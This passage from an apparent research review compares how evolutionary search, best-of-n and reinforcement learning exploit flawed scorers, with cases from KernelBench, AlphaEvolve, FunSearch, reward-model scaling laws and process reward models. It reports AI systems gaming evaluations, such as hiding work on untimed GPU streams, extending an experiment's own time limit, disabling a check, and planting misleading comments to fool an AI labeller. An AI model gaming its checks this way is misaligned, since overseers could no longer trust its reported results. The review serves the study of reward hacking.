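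The patches may account for the rest. Iterative prompting used the same unchanged model as best-of-n, and its recall was about 10 points lower on both the historical and the fictional rules. Having to avoid earlier exploits could have pushed it away from known loopholes it hadn't yet covered. But it did slightly better than best-of-n on the synthetic rules, so this explanation is incomplete.

### Could the differences be chance?

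Liu and colleagues also reran reinforcement learning on three historical environments with five different KL penalties, which gives a rough estimate of the noise. The penalty made little difference on average, but recall within a single environment varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points. If both methods are that noisy, the difference between their averages over 32 environments has a standard error of about 2 points, so reinforcement learning's lead of 7.8 points on the historical rules is unlikely to be due to run-to-run noise. Evolution's lead of 7.4 points on the fictional rules is less certain, because there were only 20 environments and probably fewer known loopholes in each.

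The model mattered at least as much as the method. With four other open models, reinforcement learning found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes, fewer than evolution found with Qwen3-30B-A3B. A comparison that used a different model for each method could easily have favored evolution.

The budget was also small. An exploit that the model writes once in a thousand attempts has only a 6% chance of appearing in 60 plans. The experiment therefore mostly tests loopholes that the model finds fairly easily and provides little evidence about rare ones. Consistent with this, the variety of the samples had a larger effect than the KL penalty. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes output less varied, cut average recall on the three environments from 0.70 to 0.57, while raising it increased recall to 0.80. Ten small updates may not move the model far enough for a KL penalty to matter,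 whereas the conciseness experiment ran GRPO for 1,000 iterations.

In the published pseudocode, EvoPrompt scores each plan only once, when the plan joins the population, and this may have held it back. A plan that a later patch forbids keeps its old score, so an obsolete exploit can remain a parent. Reinforcement learning has no such population, although its weights still reflect past rewards. Rescoring the population after every patch would remove this disadvantage, which comes from the implementation rather than from evolutionary search itself.

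### Evolution's plans were less feasible

Precision is the share of a method's plans that match a known loophole. On the historical rules, it was 91% for reinforcement learning, 84% for best-of-n and 79% for evolution. Gemini-3-flash also rated the plans from 1 to 4 on several qualities.

| Quality | Rules | Evolution | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Historical | 1.91 | 2.80 |
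| Feasibility | Synthetic | 2.13 | 2.22 |
| Feasibility | Fictional | 1.62 | 1.86 |
| Severity | Historical | 2.95 | 1.93 |
| Severity | Synthetic | 2.35 | 1.90 |
| Severity | Fictional | 2.76 | 1.67 |

The plans evolutionary search produced would do more harm if they worked, but they were less likely to work. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower likelihood to plans relying on institutions or procedures that the rules don't contain.

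If that is right, evolution may have exploited a flaw that recall doesn't count. A plan exploits the scorer if it earns points from the simulator even though nobody could carry it out. Evolution would then look more prone to exploits than its recall suggests. This is a guess, because the study doesn't report how many points the infeasible plans earned.

Liu and colleagues argue that the loopholes they found are in the rules, not the simulator. They showed the model 441 pairs of plans, in both orders, and asked which plan would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. But a search can exploit a scorer without being able to predict its scores. Sims's program could not predict which bodies would score well by falling over, yet selection found them.

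The loopholes also differed in how well they survived patching. According to Gemini-3-flash's assessment, closing evolution's loopholes would take about as many separate patches as closing those from reinforcement learning. The researchers then pooled all the methods' strategies and ran five rounds of patching, each closing the most common surviving loophole. Loopholes from reinforcement learning lasted much longer, while many of evolution's disappeared together as the shared patches accumulated. Evolution had apparently produced many variations on the same few loopholes. This is what one would expect from a small population that keeps recombining its top scorers, though the study didn't test that cause.

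Reinforcement learning also produced more plans that matched no known loophole. With near-duplicates removed, these made up 33% of its plans on the fictional rules, compared with 11% for evolution. They could be new loopholes, in which case recall understates what reinforcement learning found, or they could be failures. An unmatched plan lowers a method's precision and raises its novelty score whether or not it works, so neither score can distinguish new loopholes from failures without a check that the plans work.

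A trained model can apply what it has learned to new rules. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the historical rules alone and tested it on the other two sets. The best checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, beat direct training on those sets by more than 15 points, and so beat evolution on both too. That figure comes from picking the best checkpoint afterwards, and the model had trained on 32 other environments, so the budgets weren't equal. Still, EvoPrompt can't apply what it has found to new rules unless someone copies its population into a new prompt.

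### Limits of a language-model judge

Gemini-3-flash classified whether each plan matched a known loophole. Liu and colleagues checked its classifications on 100 pairs of a plan and a patch, half of which it had classified as matches. Two people labelled each pair and agreed on 83, and a third settled the rest. The model's classification matched the final label on 93 pairs.

That is good agreement for a single pair, but small errors have a larger effect on recall because a loophole counts as found if the judge matches it to any one of many plans. If the judge wrongly reported a match in 1% of cases, independently, a loophole that none of 60 plans exploits would still count as found 45% of the time. This would inflate all the methods' scores about equally if they produced the same number of distinct plans, but a method that produces more distinct plans has more chances of a false match.

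A long plan that mentions many tactics can also score far better than a precise plan for one. The first plan that reinforcement learning found in each historical environment matched 44% of the known loopholes on average, and one plan for airline tickets matched nine out of ten. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may give broad strategies too much credit.

The human check covered only the historical rules, so it doesn't validate the judge on the fictional ones, where evolution was ahead. Gemini-3-flash also served as the simulator and wrote the patches. If it makes errors on a certain kind of plan, those errors could affect the reward, the patches and the final count. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning finds more of the documented loopholes in realistic rules at this budget, but weaker evidence about which method exploits its scorer more.

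### Reward hacking in AlphaEvolve

An AlphaEvolve experiment needs a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluation function that scores each new program. The system can't edit the evaluation function, but it can still return something the function handles badly, as happened with the redefined list.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a study in which 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments on their own research problems. Reward hacking was a frequent failure, though the paper gives no count. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

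Before a run, a critique agent checks the experiment for likely hacks. The agent is a language model whose prompt lists patterns the AlphaEvolve team had already seen. Users can also test the evaluation function in a sandbox before starting a run that may take days. Participants found the critique useful, and it caught common flaws early, but hacks still often emerged during runs. A list of known patterns is least likely to catch new ones. The designers describe many of their support tools as simple first versions and say there is limited evidence that the tools work.

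The mathematicians therefore did much of the checking themselves. Because a program could be more than 1,000 lines long, they looked at pictures of the constructions. They also considered whether small gains in the score might be rounding error. Many started with a short run to see how the system would exploit the scoring, then changed the scoring and started again.

Changing the score to help the search can also open a new loophole. One participant wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible. The search was getting nowhere because the score gave no credit for a near miss, so the participant and the AlphaEvolve team discussed partial credit. The participant warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. Suppose the score to minimise is

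number of planes + w × (share of edges missed).

Five planes that miss 1% of the edges then score better than six planes that miss none, unless the penalty weight w is above 100, so the team suggested a high penalty. Reinforcement learning would need the same care, since a sparse reward doesn't guide it either.

### Is code especially easy to exploit?

FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, evolved programs that build large sets of points with no three in a line. Alex Novikov, one of its researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that searching over executable code is "particularly prone to reward hacking", probably more so than searching over a more restricted kind of object. FunSearch's programs changed their own input data, returned complex numbers to a scorer designed for ordinary ones, and produced vectors that triggered special cases. One program found the correct answer in memory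 and changed it to one that was easier to match.

Something similar happened in the GenProg experiment, where random variation produced a program that deleted the file of target outputs. This kind of exploit therefore does not require a language model, though a language model may find one in fewer attempts. Novikov also says that the models FunSearch used were simple and had no advanced knowledge of the mathematics, and he credits its success to gradual improvement of the code. The "informed guesses" drew more on knowledge of programming than on knowledge of the problem.

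A language model can propose an exploit before any selection takes place. The AI Scientist, a system in which language models plan, run and write up machine-learning experiments, ran code under a two-hour limit. When one experiment took too long, the model edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. A search that starts from such a model may therefore have exploits among its first candidates.

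If a language model also does the scoring, candidates can exploit it by including misleading text. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, which evolves programming puzzles and tries to collect one for every combination of ten skills. A second language model labels the skills each puzzle needs. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the generator began adding comments that described simple code as requiring advanced skills. The labeller assigned skills to match the comments, and the archive filled up with mislabelled puzzles. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labeller.

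Rainbow Teaming evolves prompts meant to make a language model respond unsafely. Its first fitness function was the probability that a classifier assigned to "unsafe". The search found prompts so unusual that the classifier misclassified safe responses as unsafe, and these prompts filled the archive. A judge that compared responses instead of scoring them was harder to exploit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents evolve by rewriting their own code, and one agent raised its score by disabling a check.

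### Faster GPU kernels, real and false

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. KernelBench is a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks. Each task comes with a reference program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and a candidate has to produce the same output in less time. The candidate's score is its speedup, the reference program's time divided by the candidate's. Researchers have used the benchmark with both evolution and reinforcement learning, which allows a nearly matched comparison of the two methods.

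In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system and the predecessor of the one Lange and colleagues describe. The company claimed that it produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found them to be bogus. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in "a number of cases" (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

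*EvoEngineer* (2025) retested the kernels Sakana released. The number of successful tasks fell from 63 to 22, and the median speedup fell from 1.13 to 0.82, which is slower than PyTorch. The 41 missing tasks shouldn't be counted as exploits, because the original figures came from scripts Sakana hadn't published, and *EvoEngineer* calls the two sets of figures incomparable. A new run of the same method with the exploit blocked reached a median speedup of 1.10, so the method could also find real improvements.

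Lange and colleagues later ran their newer evolutionary system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13. After they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49. In some of those tasks, for example, the output hardly varied between inputs, so a kernel could skip most of the calculation. Such kernels passed KernelBench's tests with false speedups of 50 to 120. The evaluation group METR had earlier called about 40 of the benchmark's tasks problematic. If Lange and colleagues excluded 40 tasks, those tasks averaged a speedup of 9.7.

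Reinforcement learning found different loopholes in the same benchmark. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a language model with GRPO on all 250 tasks, using speedup as the reward. KernelBench timed only the processor's main stream, which is one queue of work. In 82 of the 250 tasks (33%), the model's code moved work to other, untimed streams, which produced an apparent overall speedup of 18-fold. The model also learned to reduce the size of the problem and to reuse stored results, and outside users found kernels that delayed the calculation until after the timer had stopped. With these loopholes closed, the reported average speedup was 3.12-fold.

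The 33% is the only clear count from either side, but it doesn't measure reinforcement learning alone. CUDA-L1 puts earlier programs and their scores into the prompt, as LLM-guided evolution does, and also updates the weights. The CUDA-L1 paper describes evolution as the special case of its method in which the weights stay fixed. The timing exploit could have spread through the prompts, the weights or both.

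Li and colleagues did run an evolutionary version for comparison, but they report only speed.

| Method | Average speedup | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution with DeepSeek-V3 | 1.32 | 1.03 | 52.4 |
| GRPO without earlier programs in the prompt | 2.41 | 1.33 | 84.6 |
| CUDA-L1 | 3.12 | 1.42 | 120 |

The GRPO runs had an advantage because they used a version of DeepSeek-V3 that the researchers had already trained on successful kernels. The highest speedups also fall within the range of false speedups that Lange and colleagues found, so exploits may remain in all three rows. Without its best result, which came from a single task, evolution's average would drop from 1.32 to 1.11.

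CUDA-L1 averages about 3.2 on the 200 tasks that Lange and colleagues used, almost the same as the 3.13 their evolutionary system averaged before they removed the flawed tasks. CUDA-L1's average still includes those tasks, so it would probably also fall without them. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the two systems used different language models and processors, but it suggests that a similar share of both scores could come from flaws in the tasks.

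Lange and colleagues also compared their results with Kevin-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning. Their system scored much higher, and they attribute most of its speedups to KernelBench's loopholes. The difference may not be due to evolutionary search, because Kevin-32B was smaller than the models in their system and learned in an environment with fewer flaws. *Kevin* (2025) describes several repairs made to the benchmark before training to limit reward hacking. One bug had let a kernel reuse the memory in which the reference program had just left the correct answer, so a kernel that computed only part of the output could pass. Running the candidate kernel before the reference program fixed this.

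The measured rate of cheating also depends on what counts as cheating. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer kernel benchmark, rejected 589 submissions from language-model agents (14.5% of the total) as exploits. The most common kind, with 259 cases, was calculating at lower numerical precision than the task required. An engineer might consider that a legitimate optimisation, which would reduce the rate to about 8%. The rest included code that replaced the timing functions or hid work on untimed streams, as CUDA-L1 had learned to do.

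Because a language model writes the kernels, a designer can also forbid an exploit in plain words. The CUDA-L1 prompt prohibited reusing stored results or changing the size of the problem. Li and colleagues found that instructions alone couldn't stop the timing exploit, so they changed the timer. They also added a second model that uses a growing database of known hacks to inspect any sudden jump in reward. They capped unusually high rewards too, although an exploit can still earn the maximum. An evolutionary system could use the same inspector before a program enters its archive, because a single missed exploit there could become the example for every later prompt.

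## Which method exploits a learned scoring model more?

The flaws in KernelBench were mostly coding mistakes that could each be fixed by changing a few lines, but flaws in a learned scorer can't be fixed this way. To get answers that people like, developers train a reward model on pairs of answers that people have compared, then use its output as the fitness function. The model is roughly right about answers that resemble its training data, but it has to extrapolate for other answers and may score them too high or too low. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), explains that strong optimisation pushes the search into regions that the training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score.

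A learned scorer also has a derivative, which can point directly toward the scorer's errors. Suppose a scorer takes 1,000 numbers as input, but only 50 of them varied in its training data. Training fits the slopes for those 50 and leaves the other 950 at their small random starting values. Suppose also that the 50 fitted slopes are correct and have a combined length of 1, while each of the others is either 0.1 or −0.1, which gives them a combined length of 0.1 × √950, or about 3.1. A step of gradient ascent then gets about 90% of its gain in score from the 950 inputs with random slopes, because each group's gain is proportional to the square of its combined length.

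If evolution mutates all 1,000 numbers equally, it also gets about 90% of its gains from the 950 inputs that the scorer doesn't handle correctly, because the two groups of inputs contribute to differences between the children's scores in the same proportion as they do to gradient descent's gains. It needs more evaluations than gradient descent to get there. Best-of-n is safer here if it draws from a model that imitates the training data, because its candidates vary only in the 50 inputs that the scorer handles correctly. Reinforcement learning from the same model is equally safe at first, but can begin to vary the other 950 inputs as training continues. On this reasoning, how freely a search can vary its candidates matters more than whether it uses a derivative.

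### What best-of-n costs in KL divergence

Best-of-n is selection in its simplest form, and its KL divergence from the starting model has a formula. Rank all the answers the model could give by score, and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. A single draw has a uniformly distributed u. The best of n draws has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is

KL = E[ log( n·uⁿ⁻¹ ) ] = log n + (n − 1) · E[ log u ] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

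since log u averages −1/n for the winner. This comes to 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Each tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treated it as exact. If a model has two possible answers, each with a probability of one half, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws, which is usually true of long answers but not of one-word answers. If no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002.

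The formula also applies to a genetic algorithm (GA) without mutation. In a very large population, one round of two-way tournaments replaces each individual with the better of two draws, and a second round gives the best of four. Ten rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024, with a KL divergence of 5.9 from the initial distribution. Mutation lets a GA find candidates that score higher than the best one in its first population.

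Exponential tilting is an idealised form of reinforcement learning. It reweights the original policy by e^(r/β), which gives the best policy for a reward r under a KL penalty of weight β. The replicator equation, which describes both proportional selection and the natural policy gradient, produces exactly the same distribution after a time of 1/β. Comparing best-of-n with tilting therefore also compares selection by rank with selection by size of reward.

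### The founding experiment

Measuring over-optimisation against human judgement is expensive, because people would have to rate new answers throughout the run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, whose score served as the true reward. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices. They then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

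True reward rose at first and then fell under both methods. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves were

best-of-n: R = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b·log d),

where R is the true reward gained and the constants a and b differ between the methods and between proxies. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

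The curves imply that best-of-n loses its gain in true reward sooner than reinforcement learning does, relative to the KL divergence at the peak. Under best-of-n, true reward peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. But best-of-n needs far more samples to lose the whole gain than to reach the peak. A run that peaks at a KL divergence of 3, with about 54 samples, would need some 440,000.

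Whether best-of-n or reinforcement learning exploits the proxy more depends on how they are compared. Reinforcement learning both optimised and over-optimised more slowly as KL divergence increased, so by this measure best-of-n appears more prone to exploit the proxy. The two methods were much more similar when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and true reward, but its true reward peaked higher than under best-of-n.

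Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisers. Best-of-n draws every sample from the starting model, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO builds each step on the previous one, and its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Part of PPO's movement away from the starting model affects neither the proxy score nor the gold-standard score, much like the sideways movement of an evolution strategy. A low proxy gain per unit of KL can therefore result from this extra movement, even if the optimiser exploits the proxy just as readily.

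If the proxy were true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error, as in the breeder's calculation, a fixed share of any gain in proxy score would come from the error, but true reward would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall in the curves to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

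The scorer had a large and regular effect. Larger proxy scorers and more training comparisons raised the true reward that optimisation could reach, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. The size of the language model mattered much less, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same at the two sizes tested, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

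### How well the difference has held up

There is only weak later evidence that selection and gradient training fail in mathematically different ways, as the two fitted curves suggest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that use gradient descent to train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted their results well, but the best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fitted with a similar error. Over the range people usually test, the two shapes may be too close to tell apart.

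*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once, both as best-of-n uses more samples and as the penalty in exponential tilting weakens. The paper also tested a variant of best-of-n that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. With proxy scores converted to percentiles, this variant's KL divergence exceeded that of ideal tilting by less than 0.007 at equal proxy reward. Selection can thus reach a given proxy reward with almost as little KL divergence as ideal reinforcement learning. The extra KL that PPO used in the 2022 experiment probably came from how PPO moves through parameter space, not from the goal of maximising reward under a penalty.

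The percentiles matter, though, because they remove the huge outliers that tilting would favour on raw scores.

Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point a case of the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most. In one test they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only at the top of its range, where higher proxy scores meant lower true reward. If the faulty region were the top 5%, the chance of at least one sample falling there would be 40% with 10 samples and 92% with 50. From about 50 samples on, soft best-of-n, which chooses among the n answers with probabilities that rise with their scores, got about 10% more true reward than always picking the top scorer. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, likewise found that soft best-of-n reduces over-optimisation,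 especially when the proxy is poor.

In the most recent comparison of the two approaches, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined the effect of the amount of training data. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, with the proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers and applied both best-of-n and exponential tilting to them. Under both methods, the peak true reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation under best-of-n and 99.1% under tilting.

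They also proved a limit that holds for any optimiser, evolutionary or not, in a simplified model where each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The gain in true reward is at most

σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the second term, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may do harm. With 10,000 comparisons and a p of 0.01, that happens at a KL divergence of 5.3, which best-of-n reaches at around 550 samples. Ten times as much data raises the limit on K by about 2.3, enough for ten times as many samples.

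Two features of the experiment made agreement between the methods likely. Tilting only reweighted answers the starting model had already produced, whereas real reinforcement learning changes the model and can reach answers that no sample of 8,192 would contain. The fit also describes only how the peaks grow with data, so it doesn't show whether true reward falls equally fast for both methods beyond them.

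*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) shows how much further real training can go than best-of-n sampling. Its language models write programs that draw pictures, and best-of-n on an early checkpoint would have needed between a million and a hundred million samples to match what reinforcement learning achieved within 1,000 steps. That range is extrapolated from much smaller samples, and the paper cites earlier work in mathematics that put the figure at only 100 to 1,000. Still, best-of-1,000 is a fairly mild test of a reward model.

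The same remedies help both selection and reinforcement learning, as expected if both fail for the same reason. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that with ordinary best-of-n, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as the number of samples grows. When the selection rule penalises unfamiliar answers, accuracy keeps rising. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies a similar penalty during reinforcement learning, and proxy and true reward then rise together, even at KL divergences where an ordinary KL penalty no longer prevents over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping early. Wang and colleagues also cite work in which combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation under both best-of-n and PPO. These results suggest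 that unfamiliar answers cause most of the damage, whichever method finds them.

### Fooling images

None of these methods uses the scorer's gradient. Image classifiers allow a comparison with methods that do, because a search can treat the classifier's confidence as a fitness function and change the pixels directly.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would label with high confidence. They used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm, to keep the best image found so far for each label. On a network trained to read handwritten digits, every run produced images within 50 generations that the network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence, though they looked like static to a person. Gradient ascent also produced unrecognisable images that the networks labelled with near certainty, so both kinds of search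 find these errors.

On AlexNet, a larger network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, evolution's success depended on how it represented the images.

| Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: each pixel value mutates separately | 20,000 | 21.6% |
| Indirect: a small network draws the image from each pixel's position | 5,000 | 88.1% |

With the direct encoding, evolution had to coordinate 196,608 separate numbers, a task where gradients have their greatest advantage. It still reached 99% confidence for 45 of the classes. With the indirect encoding, one mutation could add a stripe or repeat a shape across the whole picture, which makes it easy to fool a classifier that responds to such features. The evolved "baseball" had red stitching on a white background and little else. Evolutionary search can therefore be very good at exploiting a learned scorer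 without derivatives if its mutations happen to produce the features that the scorer rewards.

Evolutionary search can also fool a model by changing very little of its input. The review *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes another evolutionary attack, which changes only one pixel of an image.

Some of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved against one network also fooled a second network, in some cases one with a different design, while others fooled only the network they had evolved against. A second scorer is therefore a useful check on a search's results, but agreement between two scorers doesn't prove that a result is genuine.

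The same considerations apply to designing molecules and other objects with a trained property predictor. Gradient ascent needs a continuous representation, and many points in it may not correspond to any possible molecule. A genetic algorithm that adds, removes and swaps atoms can stay among chemically valid structures, which prevents it from exploiting some of the predictor's errors. But this protection is limited, because a valid structure can still be quite unlike anything in the training data. A fair comparison would measure the true property of each method's best designs at equal predicted value.

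An engineer tuning an image generator against a learned scoring model of picture quality can backpropagate the score through the generator, use a policy gradient, or keep the best of many samples. Backpropagation should reach the scoring model's errors with the fewest evaluations, because each one shows how the score changes with every pixel. Best-of-n should need the most evaluations and may never reach those errors. Even if the three methods differ in speed, they might lose similar amounts of real quality by the time they reach the same score, as best-of-n and PPO roughly did in the 2022 experiment.

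### When the derivative gives no direction

A learned scorer can have many errors that gradient ascent cannot find because the scorer provides no useful gradient. For example, if a designer rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before the classifier receives it, the score changes only when a pixel moves to another level. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, but a large enough mutation can still change the score.

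Researchers who design defences against adversarial attacks have often mistaken the failure of ordinary gradient methods for evidence that a model's errors are gone. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and circumvented seven of them. Those defences had made ordinary gradient methods fail without removing the errors.

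*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, divides obstacles to following a gradient into three kinds. A defence can make the gradient incorrect or non-existent, as rounding does. It can add randomness that changes the gradient each time. Or it can use so many stages of calculation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows uncontrollably. Randomness also affects evolutionary search, which may select a candidate because of one lucky evaluation, but both methods can average over repeated evaluations. The other two obstacles affect only a search that needs the derivative.

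If gradient search finds no way to exploit a scoring model, that is poor evidence that the model is sound, and if it does find one, that doesn't show that evolutionary search would have failed to.

### Three searches against one scorer

The closest available comparison of direct gradients, GRPO and evolution comes from work on process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. Two separate studies between them used all three methods against one such model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

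Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues carried out the first two attacks in *Reward Under Attack* (2026). For the gradient attack, they took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and used the scorer's derivative to choose up to 100 extra tokens to raise the score. For GRPO, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with the scorer's output as its only reward. The table shows both attacks on two scorers. Skywork-1.5B uses the score of the last step, and Qwen-7B uses the lowest score of any step.

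| Scorer | Gradient attack, 100 tokens | GRPO reward | GRPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.24 → 0.95 | about 0.1 → above 0.8 | at most 3–4% |
| Qwen-7B | 0.66 → 0.44 | 1.0 within 100 steps | 0% |

Both methods succeeded on the smaller scorer. The gradient attack's tokens were mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", and they also raised the average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight problems from the following year. GRPO's gains came partly from style. Rephrasing its solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in reward.

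On Qwen-7B, the gradient attack ended with a lower score than it started with, while GRPO reached a perfect score. The GRPO-trained model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistake, so no step scored badly.

The changes each search could make explain the difference better than the information it used. The gradient attack could only insert tokens into a solution that already contained an error, and the faulty step kept the total low because the lowest step score determined it. GRPO could omit the solution entirely. The lowest-step rule also weakens the gradient, because only the worst step contributes to it at any moment, and raising that step's score can make another step the worst. A gradient attack that could delete steps might also have found the empty answer.

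In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search method, to edit correct solutions to school mathematics problems. The search used five kinds of edit, such as adding confident "verification" steps or overwriting the final number. An edit counted as an exploit only if it made the answer wrong and still raised the score. The search found 44 exploits when a solution's score was the average of its step scores, and one when it was the lowest step score. The largest of the 44 raised the score by 0.294.

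Simple arithmetic explains the gap. If a solution has k steps averaging r̄, and an edit adds m steps averaging ū, the average changes by

m/(k + m) · (ū − r̄).

Four steps that average 0.6, followed by six empty but confident steps at 0.95, gain 0.21. Adding steps can never raise the minimum.

Under the lowest-step rule, the gradient attack failed, evolution barely succeeded and GRPO succeeded completely. These results fit the idea that freedom to vary the candidate matters most, and they are a clear counterexample to the belief that access to the derivative always makes a search more dangerous. They don't rank the methods, however, because the two studies used different problems and budgets, and evolution, like the gradient attack, had to keep most of an existing solution, since none of its five edits could remove one.

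Tiwari and colleagues also measured how well the gradient attack's exploits survived small changes to the tokens. Around the 100-token attack on Skywork-1.5B, the volume under the score surface was 2.2 times as large as around random tokens. An evolution strategy tends to smooth away narrow spikes, but this exploit is too broad to be one. However, they changed the text rather than a model's weights, so how an evolution strategy would fare against this scorer remains untested.

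### Does retraining the scorer help?

Developers can add the exploits a search finds to the scorer's training data. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with the digit classifier, giving it an extra class for fooling images. The retrained network recognised the earlier fooling images, but evolution produced new ones that fooled it, and this continued over many rounds.

Shihab and Afrin's repair was more successful. After they fine-tuned the Qwen scorer on the exploits they had found, a new evolutionary search found exploits in 4% to 7% of cases, down from 15%, and the largest gain fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. In a separate replication, the number of exploits fell from 44 to 1. The repair may have lasted because the search could make only five kinds of edit, whereas the search against the digit classifier could try any possible image.

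For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculated what periodic retraining might achieve. If the developers retrain the proxy k times at equal intervals, and each stage follows the same curve as the first, the final true reward rises by

b · d · log k.

Going from one stage to four adds 1.4·b·d, and going from four to sixteen adds the same amount, so each further gain of that size takes four times as many stages. Wang and colleagues cite later work in which the gains from repeated retraining diminished.

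A repair may also fail to carry over from one search method to another. Shihab and Afrin prove that the share of known exploit types a developer has fixed does not limit how severe the worst remaining one can be. In their simulation, repairing 96% of the types still left an exploit 62% as severe as the worst one at the start. They tested the repaired scorer only with the same five kinds of edit. GRPO's one-sentence answer is not among them, so a scorer made robust to the evolutionary search could still give that answer full marks.
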